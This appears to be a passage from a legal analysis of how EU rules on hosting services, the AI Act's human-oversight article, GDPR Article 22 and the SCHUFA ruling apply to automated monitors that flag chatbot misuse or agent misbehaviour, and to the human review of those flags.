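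It is less clear whether the article covers chatbots. A hosting service stores information provided by its users at their request. This definition clearly covers a site where people share AI-generated images, and arguably covers a chatbot that keeps conversations and uploaded files. A separate duty to offer an internal appeal applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it probably does not cover private chats. Software alone may not decide these appeals. Neither duty applies when a monitor flags a company's own agent, because the company has not restricted any user's account or content.

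Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, and disregard or override the output. People who review a monitor's flags need much the same things. However, the law's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and certain police work, and does not mention monitors that look for misuse of a chatbot or misbehaviour by an agent. Most such monitors therefore seem to fall outside Article 14, although it might cover one that a company also used to evaluate its employees' conduct. Even where the article applies, it does not require a written reason for each flag.

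EU data protection law may matter more. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Human review may not be enough to take a company's bans and referrals outside this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it. The case concerned credit, and courts may not treat the loss of a chatbot account as equally serious. Still, a company whose reviewers confirm nearly every high-scoring flag could find it hard to show that a person made the decision. Results from harmless seeded cases and blind re-checks would be much better evidence of human decision-making than a policy stating that trained staff review every flag.
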